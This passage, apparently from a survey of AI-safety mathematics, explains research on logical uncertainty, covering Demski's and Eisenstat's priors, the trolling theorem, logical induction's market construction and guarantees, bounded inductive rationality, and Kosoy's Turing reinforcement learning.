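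Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, trace several such requirements to their origins. They credit Demski with the first formal statement they know of that a prior should give positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. Giving each axiom positive probability does not guarantee this, because a theory such as Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms. A prior that treated them as independent and gave each probability 0.9 would give all of them together probability 0, and no amount of conditioning could then raise that probability.

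*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version of Demski's prior that draws random computer programs instead of random sentences. One program can list infinitely many axioms, so a single draw can add all of Peano arithmetic. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version still predicts ordinary empirical data worse than the standard theory of sequence prediction, though its author calls the argument a sketch with a gap at the end. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* proposes a different prior, which does as well as possible on a standard measure of accuracy if an adversary chooses the true model. Its author ranks this prior below both versions of Demski's.

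In 2016, MIRI reported in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* that its researchers could make probabilities respect the logical relations between claims, and could separately make them match observed frequencies, such as one 7 in every ten digits of pi. They had found it difficult to do both at once.

### Why no program computes a coherent prior

Demski's prior can only be approximated, because no program can compute a coherent prior over a theory as rich as Peano arithmetic to any desired accuracy. Such a program could calculate a sentence's probability to within 1/4, then output "yes" if the result was above one half and "no" otherwise. Coherence gives theorems probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0, so the program would output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. It would also output one or the other for every undecidable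 sentence, and no program can do all of this.

No such program can exist if arithmetic is consistent. If there were one, called Judge, we could write another program, Contrary, that contains a copy of Judge and has access to its own text. Contrary runs Judge on the sentence "Contrary outputs 1", then outputs 0 if Judge returns "yes" and 1 if Judge returns "no". Contrary finishes either way, and arithmetic can prove what a finished program has output. So the sentence is refutable if Judge returns "yes" and a theorem if Judge returns "no", which means Judge is wrong in both cases.

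Faster computers don't help, because the argument holds however long a program runs. A program can produce estimates that converge to a coherent prior, as Demski's does, but it cannot in general determine how close its current estimate is, because it could then compute the prior.

Another option is to keep the worlds and accept that some of them are impossible. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) spreads probability over a kind of world description devised by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A language with finitely many predicates has finitely many of these descriptions at each level of detail, and together they cover every possibility without overlapping. If the only predicate is "red", the simplest descriptions specify whether anything red exists and whether anything that isn't red exists, which gives four combinations. The combination in which neither exists describes a world without any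 objects, which standard logic excludes.

That case is easy to spot, but Huang (2020) explains in *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* that no algorithm can pick out all the impossible descriptions. If a description is impossible, every way of filling it in is plainly inconsistent at some greater level of detail, but the reasoner can't generally know in advance how far to go. This gives a definite answer to Soares and Fallenstein's question of what an impossible possibility is, but the number of descriptions grows faster than exponentially with each level, so the computation required soon becomes astronomical.

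### Steering a belief with true statements

A computable prior can at least be coherent with respect to "and", "or" and "not", since a program can check whether a finite set of sentences is consistent in that limited sense. The reasoner could then treat proofs as observations and condition on each new theorem. But someone who chooses which theorems to show the reasoner can move its probabilities to almost any value.

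Let a be an open conjecture with probability 1/2, and let b1, b2, b3 and so on be other sentences, independent of a and of one another, each with probability 1/2. A prover shows the reasoner a proof of "a implies b1". This eliminates the case where a is true and b1 is false, which had probability 1/4. That leaves 1/4 for a and 1/2 for "not a", so the odds on a fall from 1:1 to 1:2 and its probability falls to 1/3. A proof of "a implies b2" halves the odds again.

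| Theorems shown so far | Odds on a | P(a) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1 | 1/2 |
| a implies b1 | 1:2 | 1/3 |
| a implies b1, b2 | 1:4 | 1/5 |
| a implies b1, b2, b3 | 1:8 | 1/9 |

To raise the probability of a, the prover takes independent sentences c1, c2 and so on, and proves that each one implies a. Each proof eliminates the case where that sentence is true and a is false, which halves the weight on "not a" and doubles the odds on a. Six such proofs take the odds from 1:8 to 8:1. The prover can keep moving the probability up and down like this without saying anything false or settling whether a is true.

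The first half of the trick resembles something mathematicians do. The axiom of choice implies the Banach-Tarski theorem, by which one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this might reasonably doubt the axiom. But in the general version, the implications needn't have anything to do with a. If b1 is a theorem, any statement implies it, so "a implies b1" is provable whatever a is. Similarly, a refutable c1 implies every statement. The reasoner is misled because it hasn't yet recognised b1 as a theorem or c1 as false.

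The manipulation depends on leaving out the proof that "not a" implies b1, which a fair prover would include. That proof eliminates the only remaining case where b1 is false and brings the odds on a back to 1:1.

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski proves that this works generally, using "troll" to mean a prover who selects theorems to mislead the reasoner. The simplest version of the theorem, mainly due to Garrabrant, assumes that a program computes the reasoner's probabilities, that they obey the probability axioms for "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 0. If the reasoner updates by conditioning on theorems, then for any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a troll can choose a sequence of theorems that moves that probability as close to 0 or to 1 as the troll likes.

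The proof has to show that the troll never runs out of suitable sentences. To halve the odds on a, the troll needs a theorem b whose probability given a is at most one half. If there were no such theorem, every theorem would have a probability above one half given a, and every refutable sentence would have one below one half, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by calculating these probabilities. Judge was supposed to do this, but no program can. So a suitable b always exists, and by the same argument there is another after the update.

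Demski was mainly interested in a variant in which the reasoner conditions on "b is provable" instead of on b, and assumes that whatever is provable is true. He wanted a reasoner to respond to a proof the way its earlier self would have endorsed, and thought conditioning might achieve this. The troll succeeds here too, for a wide class of sentences. Demski also shows that someone can insert extra theorems into any sequence of updates so that the probability of some undecidable sentence swings forever between values near 0 and near 1.

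The troll can also make a reasoner arbitrarily wrong about a decidable sentence, such as a claim about a digit of pi, until that sentence is proved or refuted. The reasoner often has to act before then, so the problem matters even if opinions about undecidable sentences hardly do. Demski worried more about reasoners misleading themselves than about hostile provers, since a mathematician also chooses which proofs to look for next.

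Someone at MIRI suggested that the fault lies in ignoring how the evidence was selected. A person who sees only blue balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether somebody is picking balls at random or picking out the blue ones. A reasoner who expected the troll to keep producing evidence against *a* could discount that evidence. In a follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski sketches a result that blocks some ways around the problem, noting that a weaker troll doesn't need theorems that halve the odds each time. He also came to doubt the form of coherence he had started from, and *Questioning GLS-Coherence* calls it a highly questionable model of bounded rationality.

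### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

In January 2018 Demski published Sam Eisenstat's solution as *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It reuses Demski's 2012 procedure with two changes. First, the procedure discards a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check. Second, the list now represents the sentences that the reasoner will receive from the world, in order.

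Under the second change, when a proof of "a implies b1" arrives as the fifth observation, the reasoner conditions on the claim that the fifth sentence in the list is "a implies b1". This claim is stronger than "a implies b1" itself, so the troll theorem no longer applies. The prior models each sentence shown as a random draw from one fixed distribution, restricted to sentences that don't contradict the earlier ones.

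Suppose the distribution assigns probability 0.01 to the sentence a and 0.01 to "not a". While a is unsettled, the chance that the next sentence shown is a is at least 0.01, because discarding contradictory sentences can only increase the share of the rest. If a is shown, it is true, so the probability of a can't fall below 0.01. By the same reasoning about "not a", it can't rise above 0.99. In the earlier example, seven proofs would have brought the probability of a down to 1/129, which is below 0.01, and further proofs would have kept halving the odds.

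Implications still affect the probability of a. If b1 and "not b1" also have probability 0.01 each, and no other sentence matters, then seeing "a implies b1" lowers the probability of a from 0.5 to 0.375, because "not b1" might now turn up first and rule a out. But the probabilities of all sentences must add up to 1, so a troll who keeps producing new b's has to use less and less likely ones, and their effect on a shrinks.

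For this reason the reasoner's beliefs also converge. For any undecided sentence, some finite set of sentences is large enough that the procedure will almost certainly settle that sentence before drawing another undecided sentence from outside the set. The prover can find only finitely many logical relations within a finite set, and once it has found all those it ever will, later theorems barely change the sentence's probability. The limit depends on which sentences the reasoner is eventually shown, not on their order. If these include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is a coherent distribution over the complete theories that extend it. A program can compute the probabilities at each stage to any accuracy. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the probabilities become fully coherent only in the limit.

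The protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn account of the result, pointed out that only finitely many sentences can have a probability above 0.01, or any other fixed threshold, of being drawn next. For all the others, the guaranteed limits are so close to 0 and 1 that a troll may still be able to cause large swings. One can choose the distribution to protect a few important sentences well, but arithmetic has infinite families of similar sentences, and picking out a few members of each seems arbitrary.

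The model of how sentences are shown is also false whenever somebody chooses them. The guarantee still holds because it covers every order, but the reasoner never learns what the prover is doing. After a thousand theorems that all count against a, it still expects the next one to come from the original distribution. A participant in the same discussion called this way of avoiding the trolls "a bit cheaty".

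Eisenstat's prior also gives up some logical knowledge. A reasoner using it recognises a contradiction only when "and", "or" and "not" are enough to reveal it, so the reasoner may give positive probability to combinations of sentences that arithmetic refutes until it is shown the refutation. Since the prior draws short sentences first, as Demski's original prior did, Christiano's complaint about the 90% of true claims probably applies to it too. In *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski still calls logical induction, which resists trolls without being exactly Bayesian, the gold standard.

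## Logical induction, in which beliefs change as the reasoner computes

Demski's and Eisenstat's priors both derive probabilities from a way of drawing theories at random. Garrabrant and colleagues started with the Dutch book argument instead. Since only a logically omniscient reasoner can resist every bookmaker, they limited which bookmakers the reasoner has to resist. It may lose some bets, but no betting strategy that a program can carry out in a reasonable time should win unlimited money from it while risking only a fixed amount. They call this approach logical induction. It is MIRI's main result on logical uncertainty, and nearly everything it achieves follows from that condition.

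### A market in sentences

A deductive process is a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears on the list, but the reasoner has to state its probabilities long before then.

Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollars for a share in every sentence. A share is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its own prices. The market is hypothetical and is used only to define what makes a sequence of probabilities good.

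Recording the prices each day separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but they have to count when the row of ones is long. For a long row, a person might write 0.5 on day 3, before counting, and 1 on day 4, after finding that the number of ones is even.

A trader is a strategy for betting against these prices. On day n it places an order, such as "buy three shares of A and sell two of B", and the amounts can depend on all the prices up to that day. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n within a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n⁵. The computing time allowed therefore grows each day, but only moderately.

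The amounts must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. Without this rule, some sentences would have no workable price. For example, a technique of Gödel's lets us write a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Everyone should buy this sentence if its price is below 50 cents, since it is then true, and sell it otherwise. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents profits at every price. If it has to switch gradually, it neither buys nor sells at some price in between.

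A trader is judged by what its cash and shares could be worth each day. They have a possible value for each assignment of true or false to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and marks everything on the published list as true. Many of these assignments are impossible, but the list doesn't rule them out yet. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, across all days and all these assignments, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

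For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, the theorem appears on the list on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. Before day 10, the trader has spent at most $4.50, so it can't have lost more than that. From day 10 on, every share is certainly worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents each day the price stays at 50 cents.

A trader can also profit from sentences that arithmetic never proves or disproves. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for five dollars in all, and the list later includes "A or B". In every remaining possibility, at least ten of the shares pay a dollar each, so the trader is at least five dollars ahead even if neither A nor B is ever proved.

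A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor for the deductive process.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm simulates a growing crowd of traders and chooses prices that leave the crowd with almost nothing to gain:

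1. List the traders. No general method can tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, but one can list every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and cut off any program that exceeds its limit.
2. Cap their losses. The algorithm checks the possibilities that are still open and shrinks any order that could push a trader's losses past a set budget.
3. Combine them into one trader. Each trader enters once with every whole-dollar budget, and the algorithm scales the copies down so that all their budgets together add up to a finite sum. It includes only finitely many copies on any one day and adds more as time goes on.
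4. Find prices at which the combined trader can't profit, and publish them.

If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would too. An exploiting trader never risks more than some fixed amount, so a copy with a budget above that amount places the same orders. The combined trader includes a scaled-down version of that copy, and a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited. The other copies can't cancel out this profit, because their total losses are finite.

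Step 4 looks circular, since the orders depend on the prices and the prices have to suit the orders. If the market trades only one sentence, however, a suitable price exists. If the trader buys at 0 cents and sells at a dollar, its order is zero at some price in between, and that price is suitable. If it buys even at a dollar, then a dollar is suitable, because a share never pays more than that. Similarly, if it sells even at 0 cents, then 0 is suitable.

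For many sentences at once, suppose a rule adds the trader's order for each sentence to that sentence's price and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the trader either orders nothing, buys at a dollar or sells for nothing, so it can't make a profit.

A program can't always calculate these prices exactly, but it only has to get close. It can try lists of fractions as prices until it finds one at which the combined trader could gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, 12.5 cents on the third, and so on. The combined trader's total gain then never exceeds a dollar, so neither it nor any of the traders it contains exploits the market.

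Garrabrant and colleagues claim that the algorithm is computable but not that it is fast, and they list inefficient use of resources among its drawbacks. The algorithm is inefficient because fifty unsettled sentences can have up to 2^50 combinations of truth values, about a quadrillion, and searching through lists of prices multiplies the work again.

Any logical inductor has to use more computation than the traders it resists, however clever its algorithm. Suppose a program could compute the prices in polynomial time. A trader could then run that program to find the exact price of the sentence "my price on day n is below 50 cents" before placing its order. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader buys a share. Otherwise the sentence is false and the trader sells one. Either way it gains at least 50 cents, and by waiting for each bet to settle before making another,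 it would exploit the market.

### Why the price of a hard digit approaches ten cents

Suppose that for each day there is a sentence stating that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and that the positions grow so quickly that nobody can compute the digits in time. Suppose also that one in ten of these sentences is true, and that no efficient method can pick out a group with a different share of truths.

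Suppose a share in a claim pays a dollar if the claim is true, and one in ten of the claims is true. If the reasoner keeps pricing the shares at 20 cents, a trader can sell one share in each claim. It receives 20 cents every time and pays out a dollar one time in ten, so it gains an average of ten cents a share. If the price stays at 5 cents, a buyer gains an average of five cents a share. Only prices that approach 10 cents prevent both traders from continuing to profit this way.

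The trader has to be careful, though, because the definition counts every possible outcome of its unsettled bets, including the worst. Suppose the answer to the sentence from day n appears on day 2^n. By day 1,000, only the first nine sentences have an answer. A trader that has sold one share a day has 991 bets open and could lose 80 cents on each, or about $793 in total. That possible loss keeps growing. Since the trader's possible net worth has no lower limit, it doesn't count as exploiting the market, however good its bets are.

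A more patient trader sells one share and waits for the answer before selling another. A run of early sevens can still put it in debt. But if one in ten of the digits it bets on is a 7 in the long run, its average gain tends to ten cents. Its total then grows without limit while its debt never exceeds some fixed amount, so it exploits the market. However, it trades on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then not until day 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Other traders can do better by spreading a limited budget over many open bets. Even so, a proof that the price approaches ten cents may not show when it will get close.

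Garrabrant and colleagues prove the general result for any sequence of decidable sentences that an efficient program can list and that looks random in this sense. The sequence must look random even to traders who use the market's own prices to choose their bets. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi meet this condition, so the ten-cent price depends on the digits being as hard to predict as they seem.

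### Mistakes that a trader could profit from

Most of the other theorems have the same kind of proof, which describes a mistake the reasoner might keep making and then a trader that would get rich from it.

If a price swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. So the price of every sentence converges. This holds for any computable order in which the theorems appear, so a prover who picks theorems to mislead the reasoner can't keep the reasoner's probabilities swinging.

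The limits of the prices form a coherent probability distribution. If a theorem's price stayed at 90 cents after the theorem appeared on the list, a trader could buy a share every day and gain ten cents each time without risk. If A and B can't both be true, the limit for "A or B" must equal the sum of the limits for A and B. Otherwise, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one.

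Demski's 2012 procedure also becomes coherent in the limit. A reasoner could easily get every theorem right eventually by giving every sentence probability 0 and switching each theorem to 1 when its proof appears, but this would not help anyone who needed an answer before the proof.

A logical inductor does better on sentences that follow a pattern. If an efficient program can generate a sequence of theorems, one a day, the probability the inductor gives the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, no matter how long the proofs are. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though arithmetic can't prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on any one input would prove the claim for that input, but the inductor eventually gives each new case a probability near 1 long before the run could finish.

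Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how one mathematician, G. H. Hardy, might treat the remarkable formulas of another, Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy would start to trust new ones that he couldn't yet prove.

The inductor also learns how sentences constrain one another. It may be unable to predict whether the same slow program's next output is 0, 1 or 2, but the probabilities it assigns to the three outputs eventually add up to nearly 1. The general theorem covers any linear relationship between the truth values of sentences, as long as an efficient program can list the cases. For instance, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven probabilities eventually add up to about 3, even if the inductor can't identify the true ones.

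Calibration means that about 80% of the claims to which a reasoner gives a probability of 80% turn out to be true. A logical inductor is calibrated in the long run whenever the share of true claims settles down, but that share may keep swinging. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of pi decides whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. The inductor correctly learns to give each sentence 50%, but each block is so much larger than the earlier ones combined that the latest block determines whether most sentences so far have been true. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the average error comes back close to zero infinitely often. If the predictions are spaced far enough apart that an efficient program can find out each answer before the next prediction is due, the average error on them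 converges to zero.

The conditional probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. On a given day, this ratio can exceed 1. An inductor that hasn't yet learned how "and" applies to these sentences might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which makes A 1,200% likely given B. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap conditional probabilities at 1. They prove that the capped prices form a logical inductor for the original theory with B added as an axiom, so the other theorems apply to them too. One could even start with an inductor over the rules of logic alone and condition it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

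If arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the probability went to 0, a trader with one dollar could buy one share when the price fell to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on, ending up with infinitely many shares. Because arithmetic never refutes the sentence, it would always remain possible for every share to pay.

### Twelve requirements from one condition

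In their 2017 companion paper, Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that earlier writers wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed logical inductors to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient betting strategies, and the other ten follow. The guarantees differ a good deal in when they apply.

| Requirement | What it asks for | When a logical inductor meets it |
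|---|---|---|
| Computable approximability | A program computes the probabilities and refines them | Every day |
| Coherence in the limit | The final probabilities are logically consistent | In the limit |
| Approximate coherence | Probabilities respect logical relations before the proofs arrive | Ever more closely, on efficiently listed sequences |
| Statistical patterns | Unpredictable claims get the frequency with which similar claims are true | Ever more closely, on sequences that look random |
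| Calibration | Claims with probability p are true about that often | In the long run, if the frequency settles |
| Non-dogmatism | No certainty without proof | In the limit |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | Positive probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | In the limit |
| Universal inductivity | Predictions of data that match an ideal predictor's, up to a constant factor | In the limit |
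| Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities that keep the other properties | In the same sense as each of those properties |
| Self-knowledge | Accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs | Ever more closely |
| Self-trust | Confidence in its own future beliefs | Ever more closely |
| Approximate inexploitability | No Dutch book in practice | Against efficient traders, over the whole sequence |

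Logical induction improves on earlier priors mainly in the probabilities it assigns before the reasoner finds proofs. Demski's prior gives about 0.5 to many claims in a family of which 90% are true. A logical inductor that is given the answers to earlier members of such a family approaches 0.9 on the new ones, provided that no efficient method can predict the exceptions. MIRI's researchers had previously needed separate methods to respect logical relations and to match frequencies, but a reasoner that meets the logical induction criterion does both.

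The same probabilities can also predict ordinary data if one adds new symbols that the axioms of arithmetic don't constrain and uses them to represent a sequence of observations. The limiting probabilities then predict at least as well, up to a constant factor, as the universal predictor that weights computer programs by their length. Unlike the universal predictor, they also give positive probability to sequences that encode complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic.

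Garrabrant and colleagues listed five more requirements in 2016, and logical inductors clearly fail three of them. Gaifman's requirement is that a reasoner should become certain of "every number has this property" as it sees more and more cases. No method can combine this with computability and coherence in the limit. A logical inductor comes to expect that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than any given computable bound. But its probability that arithmetic is consistent stays below 1 even in the limit, because none of these bounds rules out a "proof" whose length is a nonstandard number. The inductor also fails the requirements to run efficiently and to direct its effort to the questions that matter for a decision. It is unclear whether it handles counterlogicals and old evidence well.

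### Whether thinking or evidence moves the prices

Logical induction looks like the clearest example of the internal treatment. A price can change from one day to the next without any relevant new theorem, because the algorithm has added more traders and run them for longer. The reasoner doesn't get today's prices by conditioning yesterday's on new theorems, so it can recover from giving a true sentence probability 0, which conditioning never allows. If every price on day 23 were set to zero, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, since any trader can make only a finite profit in one day.

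However, the theorems reach the reasoner much as data would. The deductive process determines which theorems are published and when, and the reasoner cannot influence it. Each new theorem rules out some of the possibilities used to value the traders' shares. This is close to Soares and Fallenstein's suggestion that a limited reasoner keep an impossible possibility until it finds a contradiction. In the limit, the reasoner's beliefs form a coherent distribution over complete theories, the same kind of object that the environmental treatment takes as its prior.

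A defender of the internal reading can point out that the deductive process is a program, so the reasoner could run it as part of its own thinking. But the mathematics would be the same if the list came from someone else. The internal label therefore describes how the algorithm sets prices better than it describes how they are scored under the definition.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) credits logical inductors with avoiding a fallacy of earlier models of limited reasoners, which tend to treat the output of a deterministic computation as a random event. For a single digit that is hard to compute, both approaches give ten cents. They differ when the digits contain a pattern, because a logical inductor's price moves if some trader finds it.

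### Limits, costs and false suppositions

Garrabrant and colleagues raise the most obvious objections themselves, and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Nearly all the guarantees concern the limit or what happens after some unknown day. Changing the probabilities on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the criterion is met, so the criterion doesn't constrain the probabilities on any particular day. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because no program can always determine how close its prices are to a coherent limit.

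In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues defend the work as a first step towards an idealised model. They expect practical systems to rely on heuristics and approximations, but think scientists will find it easier to make those systems reliable by relating them to algorithms that provably behave well. Neither formal logic nor probability theory can provide such a model alone, because logic has trouble with self-reference and probability theory has trouble with logical uncertainty. The definition of efficiency can also be adjusted. For instance, limiting traders to about n² steps would give a less capable inductor that could run faster.

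These replies justify studying the criterion, but an engineer can't learn from them what to expect from a particular machine. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* identifies the same gap. The theory sets no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires. A user who must know by a deadline whether one program is safe also can't direct the algorithm to concentrate on that program.

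Counterlogicals pose a different problem, which more computing power wouldn't solve. Mathematicians can often say something sensible about what would follow if a theorem were false. For example, if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves that lack a property called modularity. A logical inductor can produce an answer to such a question by dividing one price by another, as long as the false supposition still has a positive price.

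But the theorem about conditional probabilities does not help here. Adding a refutable sentence to the axioms makes them inconsistent. Once the contradiction appears, there are no possibilities left in which traders' shares can be valued, so no trader's possible net worth can keep rising. Every sequence of prices then meets the criterion, even an unreasonable one. The inductor's answers may still be reasonable for a while, but nothing guarantees this, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave the question to further research.

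### Bounded agents that learn which promises to trust

Logical inductors produce probabilities but don't specify how an agent should use them to make choices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea directly to choices. Their agent faces a series of decision problems. In each, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses take the place of traders, and each one recommends an option and predicts its reward.

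The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must also test it repeatedly by following its recommendations. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that each round offers a choice between a sure payment x and the value of a distant binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and predicts a reward of x is always right, so the agent can't reject it forever, and its estimate must rise to at least x. If the agent can't predict the digits, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and predicts a reward of 0.49 earns more than that on average. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to at least 0.49, and by the same reasoning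 to any number below one half. Because the agent mustn't overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and one half on average. It can do this only by nearly always taking the digit when x is below one half and the payment when x is above, so it learns what such bets are worth without stating a probability for any digit.

The construction is simpler than the one for logical inductors. In each round the hypotheses bid for control of the decision, and no hypothesis can bid more than it owns. The winner pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.9 from the digit loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, and soon has too little left to win again. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance so that it can try again later. One suitable scheme gives hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, while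 the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero.

Since bids can only come out of wealth, the agent's total overestimate never exceeds the total allowance. Under this scheme, the allowance is about 12.3 over the first thousand rounds, so the overestimate averages at most about 0.012 a round. Unlike most of logical induction, this part of the theory gives a numerical bound after a specific number of rounds.

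The agent's computing time is also close to the minimum. If each hypothesis can use a certain number of steps per round, up to a constant factor, the agent needs that number multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, outside trivial cases, an agent can't cover all these hypotheses while staying within their limit.

Their agent can handle offers that refer to its own choice. For example, one option pays one half for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain payment and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always takes the better option can't exist here, because whichever option it chose, the other would pay more. The bounded agent learns to take the certain payment. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other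 does. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't guarantee it.

These results are still about the long run, so the agent needn't bet sensibly on digits of pi at the start. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that in practice people can't use any theory to work out what odds to accept on an open conjecture. They leave open whether a stronger version of their condition would give the kind of coherence that logical inductors have, and whether the theory can help people build better real systems.

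*Math for AI safety* (2026), which introduces mathematicians to the field, considers a more applied case, in which programs can read each other's source code. A program such as FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, so a proof it doesn't find in time has no effect on its decision. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search continues. This would give the program a degree of belief to act on, though computing the probability could take far more computation than the search.

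*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses Dutch books by traders with limited computing power as a training objective for language models. Its method includes an adversary that can learn, whereas earlier that year Andrews and Sarkar used Dutch books against language models only to measure incoherence. In the simplest Dutch book, a model gives 60% to "the digit is odd" and 60% to "the digit is even". An opponent can sell the model a ticket on each statement that pays $1 if it is true, collecting $1.20 in total and paying out only $1.

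A model that assigns 50% to both is safe from that bet, even if it could easily have worked out the digit. In logical induction, traders that find patterns across many questions push the reasoner to do better, and the theorems depend on including every efficient trader. Training against a limited set of traders loses those guarantees, so what a model learns will depend heavily on which traders are in the set.

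## A learning agent connected to a computer

The agent that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer describe learns what a bet on a digit is worth by taking many such bets, and has no separate way to investigate the mathematics. In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher whose work MIRI has partly funded, proposed connecting a learning agent to a computer that it can use to run any program for a limited time. A belief about the googolth digit of pi then becomes a belief about what the computer would return if it ran a program to compute that digit. She called this Turing reinforcement learning, because the agent is connected to a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. It is the clearest example of the environmental treatment, since the agent learns logical facts by running programs on the computer and observing the results.

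### Regret and incomplete hypotheses

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly takes an action, observes something and receives a reward. It tries to get as much reward as possible. Its regret is the difference between the reward it gets and what it could have got by following the best strategy from the start.

Suppose one slot machine pays a dollar 60% of the time and another pays a dollar 40% of the time. Someone who knew this would earn about $6,000 in 10,000 pulls. An agent that tries each machine 100 times, and then stays with whichever paid more, loses about $20 on average by testing the worse machine. It also has roughly a one in 500 chance of choosing the wrong machine, which adds about $4 to its average loss. The total, about $24, is its expected regret. A regret bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on this figure, usually by showing that the regret per round shrinks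 towards zero.

Proofs of regret bounds often assume realizability, which means that one of the agent's hypotheses completely and correctly describes its environment. An embedded agent can't store such a description, so Kosoy uses incomplete hypotheses, which predict only part of the world. For example, the hypothesis "The left machine pays at least 60% of the time" doesn't cover the right machine.

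An incomplete hypothesis amounts to the set of all environments that fit it, and the agent chooses the action whose worst result across that set is best. In the example, the left machine pays an average of 60 cents a pull in all of these environments, while the right machine may pay nothing, so the agent pulls the left. A regret bound for incomplete hypotheses guarantees that if the hypothesis is true, the agent will eventually earn about 60 cents a pull or more, whatever the rest of the world does. This requires only that the world contain some regularity the agent can learn.

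### A slow program and a fast one

In Turing reinforcement learning, an incomplete hypothesis can include a program. For example, the hypothesis might be that a physical device behaves exactly as program P would. The agent's prior already includes the fact that running the same program twice gives the same answer. Kosoy thought the prior could include some further facts about how programs work, but she doubted that an even remotely practical agent could have a prior that included anything as strong as using Peano arithmetic to prove theorems about programs.

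Her main example concerns two programs that compute the same function. P1 is short but slow, and P2 is long but fast. She leaves them abstract, but counting primes provides a concrete pair. Suppose that once a day a machine displays a number n of about a billion. It pays a dollar if the agent correctly presses "odd" or "even" for the number of primes up to n within one second. P1 tests every number up to n and counts the primes. It needs only a few lines of code but takes perhaps five minutes to run. P2 uses Ernst Meissel's nineteenth-century method for counting primes without finding each one. It needs much more code but finishes within the second.

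Let H1 be the hypothesis that P1's output is always the winning button, and H2 the same hypothesis about P2. Shorter programs get more prior weight, so suppose the odds start at 2^100 to 1 against H1 and 2^1000 to 1 against H2, each compared with the hypothesis that the winning button is random. P1 is too slow to help the agent choose, but the agent can finish running it afterwards and compare its output with the winning button. Each match doubles the odds in favour of H1. After 110 days they are about a thousand to one in its favour, but the agent still has to guess each day and earns 50 cents on average. Reaching the same odds for H2 would take about 1,010 days, or nearly three years.

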